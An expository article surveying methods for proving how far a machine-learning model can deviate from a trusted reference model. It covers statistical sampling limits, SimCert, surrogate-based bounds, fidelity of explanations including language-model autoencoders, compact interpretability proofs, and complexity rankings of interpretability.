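An auditor with no Lipschitz constant can still prove that large deviations are rare. Suppose a share p of some population has a deviation above the tolerance. The chance that n independent random draws include none of these inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). If p were ln(1/δ)/n or more, this chance would be at most δ. So if none of the n inputs exceeds the tolerance, then with confidence 1 − δ:

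p < ln(1/δ)/n

| Queries, none above the tolerance | Limit on p, 95% confidence | Limit on p, 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.69% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.069% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.00069% |

The formula does not depend on the number of features or assume smoothness, so the guarantee holds for a ten-layer network as well as for a three-leaf tree. It also allows for a few failures. If one of the 10,000 inputs exceeds the tolerance, the limit at 95% confidence rises from 0.03% to about 0.047%.

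The auditor must fix the tolerance and the number of queries in advance and draw the inputs independently. The sample also has to be new to the developer. A developer who fixes every failure in a sample and then reruns the same sample will see no failures, but this proves nothing about other inputs.

A model can deviate far from the reference on some inputs even if no sampled query reveals it. With ten features, a box spanning a fifth of each feature's range takes up about one ten-millionth of the input space. Ten thousand uniform random queries would miss a deviation confined to that box 99.9% of the time.

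### SimCert

In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) compare a pruned or quantized neural network with the original. Their program uses the weights of both networks, without sampling inputs, to prove that the outputs differ by at most ε on at least a share γ of an input region's volume. They call γ a confidence level, but it is a share of volume, unlike the 95% in a sampling guarantee.

SimCert first bounds the difference layer by layer, much as NeuroDiff does. This gives two linear functions of the input that bound the true difference from below and above. SimCert then treats the input as random, with each feature varying independently, and puts an upper bound on the probability that either function goes beyond the tolerance.

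PROVEN, an earlier program for single networks, does this last step with Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on how widely each feature can vary. SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also depends on the variance. A compressed network usually stays close to the original, so the variance of the difference is low and Bernstein's limit is often tighter.

In the paper's example, a single input x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the difference between the networks' outputs lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the networks agree to within the tolerance of 0.5 on at least 13.9% of inputs, and Bernstein's inequality raises this bound to 23.6%.

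Both figures are much lower than necessary. The upper function never exceeds 0.43, and the lower one falls below −0.5 only when x is less than about −0.56, so the networks must agree on at least 77.8% of inputs. A direct calculation like this gets harder as the number of inputs grows, but the example shows how loose a general inequality can be.

Li and colleagues also calculated how large a region around an image can be before the guarantee fails. On a three-layer network for handwritten digits, with 15 pixels free to vary, Bernstein's inequality increased the average radius from 0.021 to 0.032 when the guarantee required the networks to agree on 99.99% of the region. The gain was greater when it required agreement on only 5%, but the networks could then disagree on the other 95%.

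The most informative results are for a pruned network that classifies small colour photographs, because they include a worst-case guarantee from NeuroDiff. Thirty pixels could vary, and the tolerance was higher for heavier pruning.

| Share pruned | Tolerance | Radius, all inputs | Radius, 99.99% of inputs (PROVEN) | Radius, 99.99% of inputs (SimCert) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
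| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

Exempting 0.01% of the inputs from the guarantee increases the radius by 9% to 20%. This is a modest gain for a much weaker guarantee, and a developer of a safety-critical system might reasonably prefer the smaller region with no exceptions.

The exempt 0.01% can also make up a larger share of the inputs seen in practice. If 30 pixels vary independently, inputs with every pixel in the top 73% of its range make up less than 0.01% of the volume, so the two networks could disagree on all of them and still pass. Such inputs may be common if real changes affect many pixels together, as when a camera's exposure brightens a whole image.

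### Large deviations and new populations

A limit on how many inputs exceed the tolerance does not limit how far they exceed it. If a model deviates from the reference by more than 0.1 for at most 0.03% of a lender's applicants, or 300 in a million, the deviation for each of those applicants could be 0.11 or 0.9.

The guarantee also holds only for the population the sample came from. Suppose patients on a certain drug make up 0.02% of the population where an auditor tested a model. The model could fail for every one of them without exceeding a limit of 0.03%. At a specialist clinic where 5% of patients take the drug, the same model would fail for one patient in twenty.

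The auditor can allow for some change in the population. If no kind of patient is more than k times as common in the new population as in the old one, the share of failures is at most k times as large. With k = 20, a limit of 0.03% becomes 0.6%. But the auditor needs to know about both populations to set k, and k is infinite if the new one includes patients who could never have appeared in the old one. That possibility is part of the reason Wei and colleagues ignore likelihood.

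People may also seek out the rare inputs deliberately. If a loan applicant discovers a combination of answers that makes the model far more generous than the reference, others can copy it, and an input that was one in a million when the auditor drew the sample may soon be common.

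## Using an explanation to bound the model it explains

Some models are too complicated to compare with a reference directly, but a simpler surrogate may be easy to compare. Wei and colleagues show that the surrogate's deviation from the reference can then bound the original model's deviation. This requires knowing the surrogate's largest error on any input, which common post hoc explanations don't provide.

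### The surrogate inequality

Let f be the model, f̂ its surrogate and f₀ the reference, and let D be the absolute difference. Two numbers cannot be further apart than the sum of their distances from a third number. For every input x, therefore:

|f(x) − f₀(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f̂(x)| + |f̂(x) − f₀(x)|

Neither term on the right can exceed its own maximum over C, so:

max |f(x) − f₀(x)| ≤ max |f(x) − f̂(x)| + max |f̂(x) − f₀(x)|

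The term max |f(x) − f̂(x)| is the surrogate's worst error in imitating the model, and a proven limit on it guarantees uniform fidelity. The last term is the surrogate's maximum deviation from the reference f₀, which is easy to compute if, for example, f̂ is an additive model and f₀ is a tree.

Suppose the lender has a black box and an additive surrogate that never differs from it by more than 0.05. If the surrogate's maximum deviation from the reference tree is 0.2, the black box's maximum deviation is at most 0.25. It is also at least 0.15, because the surrogate deviates by 0.2 for some applicant, and the black box can be at most 0.05 closer to the reference for that applicant.

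The squared difference does not obey this inequality. With outputs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the squared difference between the first and last is 0.36, but the squared differences between consecutive outputs add up to only 0.18. A lender who prefers squares can bound the absolute difference and square that bound.

### Why an average error gives no bound

If 0.05 is the surrogate's average error instead of its largest, the calculated bound may not hold. The surrogate could match the black box exactly for 95% of applicants and be off by 1 for the rest. Where the surrogate and the reference both output 0, the black box might output 1, so it could deviate from the reference by as much as the scale allows.

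Common explanation methods control only their average error. LIME, for example, explains a prediction by making many altered copies of the input, running the model on them and fitting a linear model to the results. The fit minimizes the average squared error, with more weight on the copies closest to the original input.

Newer methods can fit the model more closely but still measure fidelity as an average. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) calculates the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) over 50,000 synthetic inputs near the one it explains. A surrogate that was off by 1 on one of these inputs and exact on the others would have a root-mean-square error of only 0.0045.

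### Making a biased model look harmless

A dishonest developer can exploit the way an explanation method chooses its sample. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. SHAP, like LIME, is a popular method that queries a model on altered inputs. Both methods change features with little regard for how they go together, so the altered copies often look unlike real records.

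The researchers trained a detector to distinguish real inputs from altered copies and built it into a biased model. The model based its predictions on race when an input looked real, and on unrelated, harmless features when it looked like an altered copy. On the COMPAS data, LIME and SHAP could then rank the harmless features above race, even though the model used race to make its predictions about real defendants.

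In terms of the inequality, the surrogate imitated the model well on the altered copies and badly on real defendants. Comparing the model on real records with a reference that ignored race would have exposed large deviations, and would not have required an explanation of the model. *SHLIME* (2025) looks for ways to make LIME and SHAP resist this attack. Even if they did, their largest error would still be unknown.

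### Why uniform fidelity is hard to prove

Finding the surrogate's largest error is itself a maximum deviation problem, with the surrogate in place of the reference. In 2022, Wei and colleagues knew of no post hoc method that guaranteed a limit on this error, and warned that finding one might be no easier than solving the original problem.

Finding the surrogate's largest error can be just as hard, as the neural network built from a logical formula shows. A surrogate that always outputs 0 matches that network on every input if the formula has no solution, and is off by 1 on at least one input if it has one. Finding the largest error therefore determines whether the formula has a solution.

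A surrogate can still save work, because the proof of its fidelity does not involve the reference. A supplier could prove uniform fidelity once, using its secret weights, and have a trusted third party check the proof. Any hospital could then compare the published surrogate with its own reference.

The form of the surrogate also limits how faithful it can be. Wei and colleagues suggest that a random forest or boosted trees might replicate a network on tabular data, so that developers could use the methods for tree ensembles. But an ensemble's output jumps at its thresholds, while a ReLU network's output changes continuously. As with the lender's tree and a smooth model, the surrogate's error near each jump must be at least about half the size of the jump, so a surrogate with a uniform fidelity of 0.05 can't have a jump larger than 0.1.

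### Surrogates with a proven worst-case error

Some surrogates have no error. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes "born-again trees". A born-again tree is the smallest single tree that makes the same predictions as an ensemble on every input, and finding it is NP-hard. If the tree reproduces the ensemble's scores as well as its labels, the method for two trees gives the ensemble's exact maximum deviation.

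The lending ensemble of two trees has such an equivalent, the merged tree with seven leaves. Larger ensembles may have no equivalent of a manageable size. Twenty trees with two leaves each, all testing different features, can produce 2²⁰ different averages, and a single tree would need a leaf for each of these million or so outputs. (This particular ensemble is also an additive model, so it is easy to check anyway.)

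Bemporad (2026), in *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds*, instead trains the surrogate to have a small worst-case error. The method works for any function that a program can evaluate wherever it likes:

1. Evaluate the original function on a starting sample of inputs.
2. Fit the surrogate, often a small neural network, by minimizing its largest error on the sample.
3. Search the whole input set for the surrogate's worst error.
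4. Add that input to the sample and repeat until the error is small enough or the budget runs out.

The largest error is awkward to minimize because it can switch abruptly from one input to another. Bemporad replaces it with a smooth approximation:

(1/γ) × ln(sum over the sample of e^(γ × error) + e^(−γ × error))

For N inputs, this exceeds the largest absolute error by at most ln(2N)/γ. With 1,000 inputs and γ = 100, the excess is at most 0.076, and a larger γ reduces it.

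The result is a guarantee only if the search in step 3 finds the worst error. Bemporad proves that a standard search method gets within any chosen distance of the worst error after enough steps, provided both functions have a Lipschitz constant. An auditor needs the same condition to get a guarantee from queries, and the number of steps can grow just as quickly with the number of features. The approach therefore suits small problems, such as replacing a slow control law with a faster approximation.

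Bemporad also calculates limits on the surrogate's error that vary with the input. A second model estimates the size of the error at each input, and another search finds how much to scale up the estimates so that they cover every actual error. These limits can tighten the surrogate inequality. Suppose the surrogate's error reaches 0.05 only where the surrogate deviates from the reference by at most 0.08, and is at most 0.01 everywhere else. If the surrogate's maximum deviation from the reference is 0.2, the limit on the model's deviation falls from 0.25 to 0.21.

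### Fidelity inside a language model

Researchers also use surrogates to explain parts of large language models. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs one layer's activations from a small set of active features, each with a readable label. A transcoder similarly approximates a calculation within a layer. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable these explanations are and how far they can depart from the model.

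The first test replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. In the least stable layer of GPT-2, an older language model, the autoencoder's two lists had an overlap of 0.27, or roughly eight or nine shared features. When another model rephrased the sentence, the overlap was 0.05, or about two features. Other models and explanations were often more stable, with overlaps of up to 0.70 after a single synonym.

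A change in the features does not prove that the explanation is wrong, because the model's calculation may have changed too. Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to bound the largest gap between the explanation and the part of the model it replaces. For the autoencoder in layer 1 of GPT-2, the verifier typically showed that none of the layer's numbers could be off by more than 1, but rephrasing a sentence can change the model's own numbers by that much. The bounds were larger for later layers. Attacks also found larger errors there, so the larger bounds were not due only to the verifier overestimating the error.

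The team then retrained the layer 6 autoencoder to keep its worst-case error small. The retrained autoencoder had a proven limit about 90% lower and used 81% fewer active features. Even so, the verifier could guarantee that only two or three of the top 20 features would stay in the top 20. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the model, which changes its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-synonym edits.

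These guarantees cover only a region around the internal states that a set of altered sentences produced, because verifiers cannot yet follow every possible alteration through the whole model. They also apply to one layer at a time, and a small error in one layer may grow in later ones, so they do not directly bound the model's final output.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verifiers to find circuits, which are small parts of a network that account for a particular behaviour. Its algorithms can guarantee that a circuit agrees with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. In tests on vision models, these circuits were considerably more robust than those from standard methods. The surrogate inequality would require a region that covers all of C.

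### Quantile regression

Wei and colleagues propose quantile regression as a more practical way to build a surrogate. It fits a curve that lies above a chosen share of the data. For the 99% quantile, the fit penalizes an underestimate 99 times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so about 99% of the model's outputs in the sample fall below the curve. A second curve, for the 1% quantile, gives a lower limit.

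If the model stayed between the upper curve u and the lower curve l everywhere, it could exceed the reference f₀ by at most the maximum of u − f₀ and fall short of it by at most the maximum of f₀ − l. Both maxima are easy to calculate with additive curves and a reference tree.

But the curves leave some outputs outside by design, and the fit does not limit how far outside they can be. Using a higher quantile leaves out fewer of the sample's outputs but guarantees nothing about inputs that are not in the sample. Checking the curves on a new random sample would give only the usual statistical guarantee that exceptions are rare.

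Quantile regression is therefore better for suggesting limits than for proving them. A developer could fit the curves, use a verifier to try to prove that the model stays between them, and widen them wherever the proof fails. Wei and colleagues leave open whether quantile regression alone can give even an approximate guarantee.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Researchers can try to work out what a network's weights do, instead of building a surrogate from its outputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of understanding to shorten proofs about a network's accuracy.

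Their networks were transformers, the design behind most language models, with only one layer. Each received four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. The team trained 151 networks from different random starting points, and the networks averaged 99.92% accuracy over all 16.8 million possible sequences.

The networks solved the task by attending more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attended to. Raising a number by 1 multiplied its attention relative to the others by about 3.4, so in the sequence 49, 49, 49, 50, the 50 would get about 53% of the attention.

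Each proof combines a program that computes a lower bound on a network's accuracy with a mathematical argument that the bound is valid. The team wrote 102 such programs and measured each proof's length by how much calculation its program performs. The simplest program runs the network on every input sequence.

A shorter proof uses the fact that the network takes a weighted average over the numbers it attends to. The program checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and possibly one other. If the network is right on all the simpler versions of a sequence, it must be right on that sequence too. For (5, 20, 50, 31), the simpler versions include (5, 5, 50, 31) and (20, 20, 50, 31). The researchers call this proof cubic because the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

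The other 100 programs are subcubic. They avoid some combinations by assuming the worst case for each part of the calculation separately. The table shows the average accuracy that several of the programs could prove.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
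| Subcubic, two parts simplified | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Subcubic, without the averaging step | 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less calculation than checking every sequence, and loses less than five percentage points. Reducing the calculation by a further factor of about 16 loses another 25 points.

The averaging step reduces the error from treating connected quantities separately. Suppose a program needs the minimum of y + (10 − y + z), where y is 0 or 10 and z is 0 or 1. The true minimum is 10. Minimizing the two parts separately gives 0, because one part uses y = 0 and the other uses y = 10. The program can instead move the second part's average over z, which is 10.5 − y, into the first part. The first part then always equals 10.5, and the second part becomes z − 0.5, which is at least −0.5. Adding the two minimums gives the correct 10.

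### What a bound on accuracy leaves out

In these proofs, the true maximum of the four numbers serves as the reference model, and the guarantee is that the network matches it on at least a certain share of sequences. A proven accuracy of 95.3% leaves almost 800,000 sequences without a guarantee. The network is probably right on most of them, since its actual error rate is about 0.08%. But the proof does not limit how far off the network can be when it is wrong, whether by 1 or by 60.

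The task also has a reference that is correct by definition, which is rare in practice. For loan decisions or medical diagnoses, a developer would have to use a trusted model as the reference instead.

### Small errors that compound

The main obstacle Gross and colleagues report is noise, meaning small effects in the weights that their explanation does not cover. Suppose a calculation contains a hundred unrelated errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative. They typically add up to about 0.1 because most cancel. Without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof has to allow for a total of 1.

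This problem arose in the calculation of attention, which multiplies four matrices (tables of weights) together. The component of the product that measures the size of a number is about 620 times larger than the next one, so replacing the whole product with that component causes little error. Approximating each of the four matrices separately would take less calculation, but the error limit would have to allow for the worst combination of their small errors. That limit is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the resulting accuracy bound trivial.

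How the proof accounts for errors can matter more than the approximation itself. For a simplified version of the last number's direct effect on the output, one way of bounding the error gave a proven accuracy of 63.3%, and a cruder one gave 0.0003%. Networks that fitted the simplified explanation of attention more closely tended to get better bounds from proofs of the same length.

Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why their noise stays small. They suggest replacing worst-case limits with estimates of typical behaviour, but that would remove the guarantee.

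### An idealised network as the surrogate

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to a harder task. A network took two of the 120 ways to reorder five objects and had to name the single reordering with the same effect as performing one after the other. Two earlier papers had given different explanations of how networks do this.

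The proof uses the surrogate inequality almost directly:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input, find a lower limit on its margin, the amount by which the correct answer's score exceeds every other score.
3. Find an upper limit on how much smaller the real network's margin could be.
4. Count the inputs where the first limit is larger than the second.

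If the idealised network has a margin of 8 and the real network's margin can be at most 5 smaller, the real network still prefers the correct answer by at least 3. This calculation shows which inputs have a guarantee, which a percentage alone does not. The idealised network is so symmetric that running it once is enough to check its accuracy on all 14,400 pairs.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks to 100% accuracy. Their proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for checking every pair. It showed that 45 of the networks were at least 95% accurate, but proved nothing about roughly half. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations failed for every network, because the idealised and real networks could differ by more than the margin.

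When the team examined the networks without a good bound, it often found specific ways they departed from the explanation. The 55 networks without these departures had an average proven accuracy of 91.7%. However, a failed proof does not show that an explanation is false, because the proof may have used limits that were too loose.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares four ways of explaining networks against criteria from the philosophy of science, and finds compact proofs promising because they meet many of those criteria. A successful proof is stronger evidence than an explanation that merely sounds plausible. But the savings in these experiments are useful only if they carry over to networks too large to check exhaustively.

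### Attempts to automate the proofs

So far, researchers have had to write each kind of proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to generate one from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs many layers from a single set of features. The proof follows the reconstruction error through the network:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error in this layer

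K is the layer's Lipschitz constant. If K is 3 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit is 0.01 after one layer, 0.04 after two and 1.21 after five.

Part of the new error comes from interactions between features. Suppose one feature contributes +1 to a ReLU neuron and another contributes −1. Applying the ReLU to each contribution separately gives 1 and 0, which add up to 1, but the neuron actually outputs 0 because the contributions cancel before the ReLU is applied. A proof that treats features one at a time has to allow for this difference.

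The paper therefore trains crosscoders with a penalty on interactions. In one layer of a small language model that writes children's stories, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance of the full reconstruction, compared with 10% without the penalty. The method gives useful limits for individual layers of this kind, but the limits for the whole model are still too loose to prove anything.

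## Whether interpretability is what makes the guarantee possible

Wei and colleagues argue for interpretable models partly because their safety is easier to assess. But a program can bound a model's deviation without anyone reading the model. The method for two trees works the same way whether a tree has eight leaves or five thousand. Readable models may therefore be easy to bound for some reason other than their readability.

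### Ranking models by how hard questions about them are

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, offer the most direct support for a link between interpretability and the guarantee. To formalize the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, they propose ranking types of model by how much computation it takes, in the worst case, to answer a given question about them.

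Suppose a question about models of type 1 belongs to a complexity class K₁, and the same question about models of type 2 is hard for a class K₂. If K₁ is strictly smaller than K₂, then type 1 is strictly more interpretable for that question. For example, K₁ could be P, the problems a fast algorithm can solve, and K₂ NP.

In the running example, a journal uses a model to reject papers, and a rejected author wants to know why. The author might ask for the smallest change that would get the paper accepted, or for a few features that guarantee rejection whatever else the paper contains. The author might also ask what share of papers with certain features the journal accepts.

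Barceló and colleagues answer these questions for models whose features and outputs are all binary. Their decision diagrams are like decision trees, except that branches may rejoin. A perceptron adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cut-off.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips the label? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
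| Do these features guarantee the label? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs with these features get a "yes"? | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Easy" means the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. Σ₂ᵖ and #P are classes that specialists believe are harder than NP. The standard #P-complete problem is counting the solutions of a logical formula.

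The second question can be written as a maximum deviation problem. Suppose an author asks whether a paper's length and font size alone guarantee its rejection. Let the reference model reject everything, let C contain every paper with that length and font size, and let D be 1 when two labels differ and 0 otherwise. The two features guarantee rejection exactly when the maximum deviation is zero. This calculation is easy for diagrams and perceptrons and hard for networks, which matches the pattern Wei and colleagues found.

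The other rows show how much the ranking depends on the question. Perceptrons are more interpretable than diagrams for finding the smallest set of features, but less interpretable for counting. An auditor could therefore find a linear model's largest deviation quickly and still struggle to count the inputs where the deviation exceeds the tolerance.

Barceló and colleagues define interpretability as a kind of easy checking, so their work cannot show that readability causes easy checking. They do not claim that this is the right notion of interpretability, which most definitions tie to human readers. Their definition is also a weak measure of readability because it compares whole types of model, giving a tree with ten leaves the same rank as a tree with ten thousand. The result is still informative, because the formal ranking mostly agrees with the informal one and puts shallow networks ahead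 of deep ones for some questions.

### The same questions for additive models

*Additive Models Explained* applies this approach to additive models and gets more complicated results. It considers one-feature functions that are splines, neural networks or sums of boosted trees. It also distinguishes features by whether they take values from a short, fixed list, a wide range of whole numbers or a continuous range.

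The paper also covers the problem of deciding whether a feature is redundant, meaning that changing it never alters any label. Another problem is computing a feature's Shapley value, which measures its contribution to a prediction by averaging over all the ways of combining it with other features. The table summarizes the results, with "hard" meaning at least as hard as an NP-complete or coNP-complete problem.

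| Question | Short list of values, any function | Wide range, splines | Wide range, networks or boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change, guaranteed label, smallest guaranteeing set | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Redundant feature | Hard | Hard for whole numbers, easy for continuous features | Hard |
| Number of inputs with a given label | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Shapley value for a label | Hard | Hard | Hard |
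| Shapley value for a predicted amount | Easy | Easy | Hard |

The first row depends on whether a program can find the minimum and maximum of each one-feature function. In the lending example, suppose the additive model approves anyone with a total above zero. An applicant with little debt (+1) and a high income (+2) has a total of 3. If income stays the same, the worst debt score (−1) still leaves a total of 1, so a high income guarantees approval. If only debt stays the same, the worst income score brings the total to zero, so low debt does not guarantee approval.

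The program can also rank the features by how far each could lower the total. Here income could lower it by 3 and debt by 2. Fixing the features at the top of the ranking first gives the smallest set that guarantees the label, and changing them first gives the smallest change that flips it. The ranking uses the same minima and maxima as the search for the maximum deviation, so whatever makes them hard to find makes both the ranking and the search hard.

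Some of the hard entries are easier in practice. With 46 yes-or-no features and whole-number weights between −10 and 10, a linear model has at most 921 possible totals. A program can add one feature at a time and record how many inputs reach each total. This takes about 42,000 counts, instead of checking 70 trillion inputs separately. *Additive Models Explained* uses this idea to show that counting becomes manageable when each feature has few possible values and the model stores its numbers with low precision.

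### A conflict over boosted trees

The last column lists explainable boosting machines as hard cases, but Wei and colleagues treat them as easy. The two classifications cannot both be right, because the two papers define these models the same way. In both, each one-feature function is a sum of trees that compare that feature with thresholds.

Such a sum can change only at a threshold. If a thousand trees have three thresholds each, the sum has at most 3,001 flat pieces, few enough to search one by one, as Wei and colleagues do.

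The hardness proof in *Additive Models Explained* relies on encoding a logical formula in a single whole-number feature, where each binary digit is supposed to represent one true-or-false condition. To read the digit for 2, a tree tests whether the number is at least 2, but that test doesn't determine the digit. For example, 4 is at least 2, but its digit for 2 is zero (4 is 100 in binary).

A small example shows how the proof fails. With three digits, the trees test whether the number is at least 4, at least 2 and at least 1:

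| Number | Binary digits | Results of the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | No, no, no |
| 1 | 001 | No, no, yes |
| 2 or 3 | 010 or 011 | No, yes, yes |
| 4 to 7 | 100 to 111 | Yes, yes, yes |

The tests can produce only four of the eight possible patterns: 000, 001, 011 and 111. If a formula is true for these four and false for the rest, the proof builds one tree for each of the four, and for every number from 0 to 7 exactly one tree outputs 1. The model therefore always gives the label "yes", as if the formula were true for all eight patterns. With 46 digits, the tests could produce only 47 of about 70 trillion patterns.

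Adding thresholds does not fix the argument. The last binary digit changes from every whole number to the next, so trees would need a threshold between each pair of consecutive whole numbers to read it correctly. For 46 digits, the model would need about 70 trillion thresholds, which is too many because a proof of hardness has to use a model of reasonable size.

Wei and colleagues are therefore right about explainable boosting machines. The paper's method for splines also works for any function whose minimum and maximum are easy to find, so the questions in the first row are easy for boosted trees too. The claim about Shapley values for amounts has a similar problem. The paper extends it from networks to boosted trees because a program can convert the trees into a network, but this shows only that boosted trees are no harder than networks. If all values of a feature are equally likely, the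 calculation needs only an average over the flat pieces.

The result for networks does hold, because a deep network really can read binary digits. For a whole number x from 0 to 7, ReLU(x − 3) − ReLU(x − 4) is 1 if x is at least 4 and 0 otherwise. The network subtracts 4 times this digit from x, and its next layers read the digit for 2 from the remainder in the same way. It can then feed the digits into a network that represents the formula. (One formula in the paper's own construction should equal 1 for every value between 0 and 1 but equals 0 at 1. The version here avoids that step.)

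Each extra tree in a boosted model adds a few pieces to the curve, but each extra layer in a network can multiply the number of pieces. A network with a few dozen layers can therefore have more pieces than any program could check one by one, even if it has only one input.

### Where readability and easy checking come apart

A model can be readable or easy to bound without being both. The table compares several kinds of model with the lender's three-leaf reference tree.

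| Model | Can a person read it? | Is its maximum deviation easy to find? |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with 10,000 leaves | No | Yes, with at most 30,000 pairs of leaves |
| Linear model with 5,000 features | No | Yes, with about 30,000 look-ups |
| Network with a small, proven Lipschitz constant | No | Easier than for an arbitrary network |
| Short list of rules with several conditions each | Usually | No fast method works for every list |
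| Additive model with a deep network for each feature | Usually, from its plots | No fast method works for every model |

In the linear model, a program can add up the weights and immediately find a large combined effect that a reader checking them one at a time could easily miss. Suppose each of the model's 5,000 features runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.002 in log-odds. Each weight is small, but together they can raise the log-odds by 10, for instance from −5 to 5, which moves the probability from 0.7% to 99.3%.

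The additive models in the last row that are provably hard to bound have curves that may rise and fall billions of times, too often for a plot of them to be readable. An ordinary neural additive model has much smoother curves, which a verifier can often bound closely.

The choice of reference also affects how easy a guarantee is to compute. A feature-by-feature search can find the largest gap in probability between an additive logistic model and a small tree, but not between two additive logistic models, however readable they are. The difficulty therefore depends on the combination of the two models and the deviation function.

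A developer can guarantee a bound even for a black box, a model that nobody understands. Suppose a program runs the reference alongside the black box and keeps the final output within 0.2 of the reference. If the reference gives an applicant 0.1 and the black box gives 0.7, the system outputs 0.3. This limit discards the black box's largest improvements along with its largest errors, because the system cannot distinguish between them.

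In the cases where an exact search is fast, the problem splits into small parts. A tree divides the inputs into boxes with constant outputs, and an additive model lets a program search each feature separately. People also read models in parts, following one path through a tree or looking at one curve at a time, which probably explains why readable models are often easy to bound. But a program can work through far more parts than a person can.

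### The charge of circularity

A critic could object that the bandit argument by Wei and colleagues assumes its conclusion. They suppose that anyone can easily divide an interpretable function into a few smooth pieces, and then prove that functions with a few smooth pieces are easier to search. On this view, the proof depends only on the smooth pieces and not on whether the function is interpretable.

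They assume that interpretable functions have a few smooth pieces, but not that every function with a few smooth pieces is interpretable. They can therefore add that the better search bound would also apply to neural networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, without having to call those networks interpretable. This example confirms that smoothness produces the better bound, with or without interpretability.

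Wei and colleagues concede that some of their results may be unsurprising, but say that one of their contributions is "to identify precise properties that allow them to hold". They add that familiar measures of a model's complexity, such as its number of leaves or the smoothness of its curves, also indicate how hard it is to find the maximum deviation.

This is a good defence of the results for trees and additive models, which are theorems about specific structures and need no definition of interpretability. It is weaker for the bandit bound, which depends mostly on the assumption. It also changes the practical advice, because a regulator who wants worst-case guarantees should then ask for a structure that a program can search. That requirement would admit a tree with 10,000 leaves and might exclude a short list of complicated rules.

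The second meaning of complexity is also fairly loose. Going from eight leaves to 10,000 makes a tree unreadable but barely slows the search. A developer who keeps a tree small for the sake of the guarantee gives up flexibility and gains very little.

### What readability adds once the maximum is known

An expert can sometimes judge the worst-case input without reading either model. A loan officer who sees an applicant with heavy debts and a 70% chance of approval may object straight away.

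A readable model helps people see how far a problem extends. In the mortgage example, the boosting machine's curves show that its large score for a preapproval request applies to everyone who makes one, not only to the unusual applicants the search found. Experts can also use the curves to check parts of the model that the search did not flag. Wei and colleagues report that the log-odds of approval drop abruptly at a debt ratio of around 50%, and again when the loan reaches 80% and 100% of the property's value. A lender can compare these points with its own rules.

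A readable model is also easier to repair. The lender's additive model had a maximum deviation of 0.631 because a high income outweighed a debt ratio above 50%. If the loan officers lower the score for a high income from 2 to 1, the maximum deviation falls to 0.4. They can also see what else this changes: applicants with a high income and little debt drop from 0.953 to 0.881. The lender can then decide whether that drop is acceptable.

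A developer could repair a neural network by retraining it, but retraining may change its outputs anywhere, so the developer would have to repeat the whole verification to check for new problems. This is possible if the network is small enough to verify. The engineers who rejected neural networks for pneumonia in the 1990s had no such verification tool. If they could have searched for each remaining large deviation, they would have had less reason to fear further hidden patterns.

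Readability also has risks. Wei and colleagues note that explanations can leak personal information or trade secrets, lead to more appeals, and help people manipulate their answers. More appeals may burden the lender but help applicants it wrongly refused. Manipulation is more worrying for a worst-case guarantee, because someone who can read a model can look for the same extreme inputs as an auditor.

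### The cost in accuracy

If a guarantee needs only a searchable structure, then the cost in accuracy may be lower than the usual contrast between readable models and black boxes suggests. The results for explainable boosting machines on the Adult Income data illustrate this:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reference tree with eight leaves | 85.0% |
| Best logistic regression | 85.3% |
| Boosting machine with 4 bins per feature | 85.8% |
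| Boosting machine with 8 bins | 86.2% |
| Boosting machine with 32 bins | 87.0% |
| Boosting machine with 256 bins | 87.2% |

Wei and colleagues chose the model with eight bins for their main example because it was simple and only one percentage point less accurate than the best model. Its only advantage is that it is easier to read. A curve with 256 steps is harder to read than one with eight, but a program can search both exactly, and on the mortgage data the number of bins made little difference to the computing time. A developer who cares only about the guarantee could therefore choose the most accurate model.

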